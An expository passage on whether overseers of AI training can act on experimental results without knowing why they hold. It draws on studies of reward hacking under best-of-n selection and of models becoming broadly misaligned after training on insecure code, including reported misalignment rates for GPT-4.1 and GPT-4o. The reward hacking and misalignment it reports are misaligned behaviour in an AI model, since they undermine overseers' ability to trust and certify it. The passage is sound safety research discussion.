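Suppose an overseer establishes by experiment that removing a component reliably reduces reward hacking, but nobody knows why. One view is that this result is enough to act on, because the experiments tested the effect of removing it directly, whereas a proposed mechanism may be wrong.

Africa and Mani's experiments support this view. Some of their methods sample several answers, score them and train on the best. They proved that this selection should increase misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, and reduce it if they are less often misaligned. The measured relationship between score and misalignment was nearly flat in most cases, and training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as much as training on the best one. Selection therefore couldn't explain most of the effects, and someone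 who had relied on the theory would have expected almost no change.

The opposing view is that without knowing the mechanism behind a dependence, it is hard to predict where the dependence will stop holding. An earlier team had found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the prompts requested the code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with questions worded like those training prompts, and 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% of GPT-4o's. The original comparison was sound for the questions it used. The idea that models learn behaviours tied to particular contexts describes only part of the mechanism, but it gave a reason to try questions that resemble the training prompts.

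Which view is right depends on what the overseer has to decide. Someone approving the removal of one component from one configuration can rerun the configuration without it on enough seeds, test the responses that matter and act on the result without knowing why it happened. But someone certifying that a model will behave well for millions of users can't test every prompt, so they need some reason to think the untested prompts are like the tested ones. Past results alone don't provide that reason, though experiments can check it.
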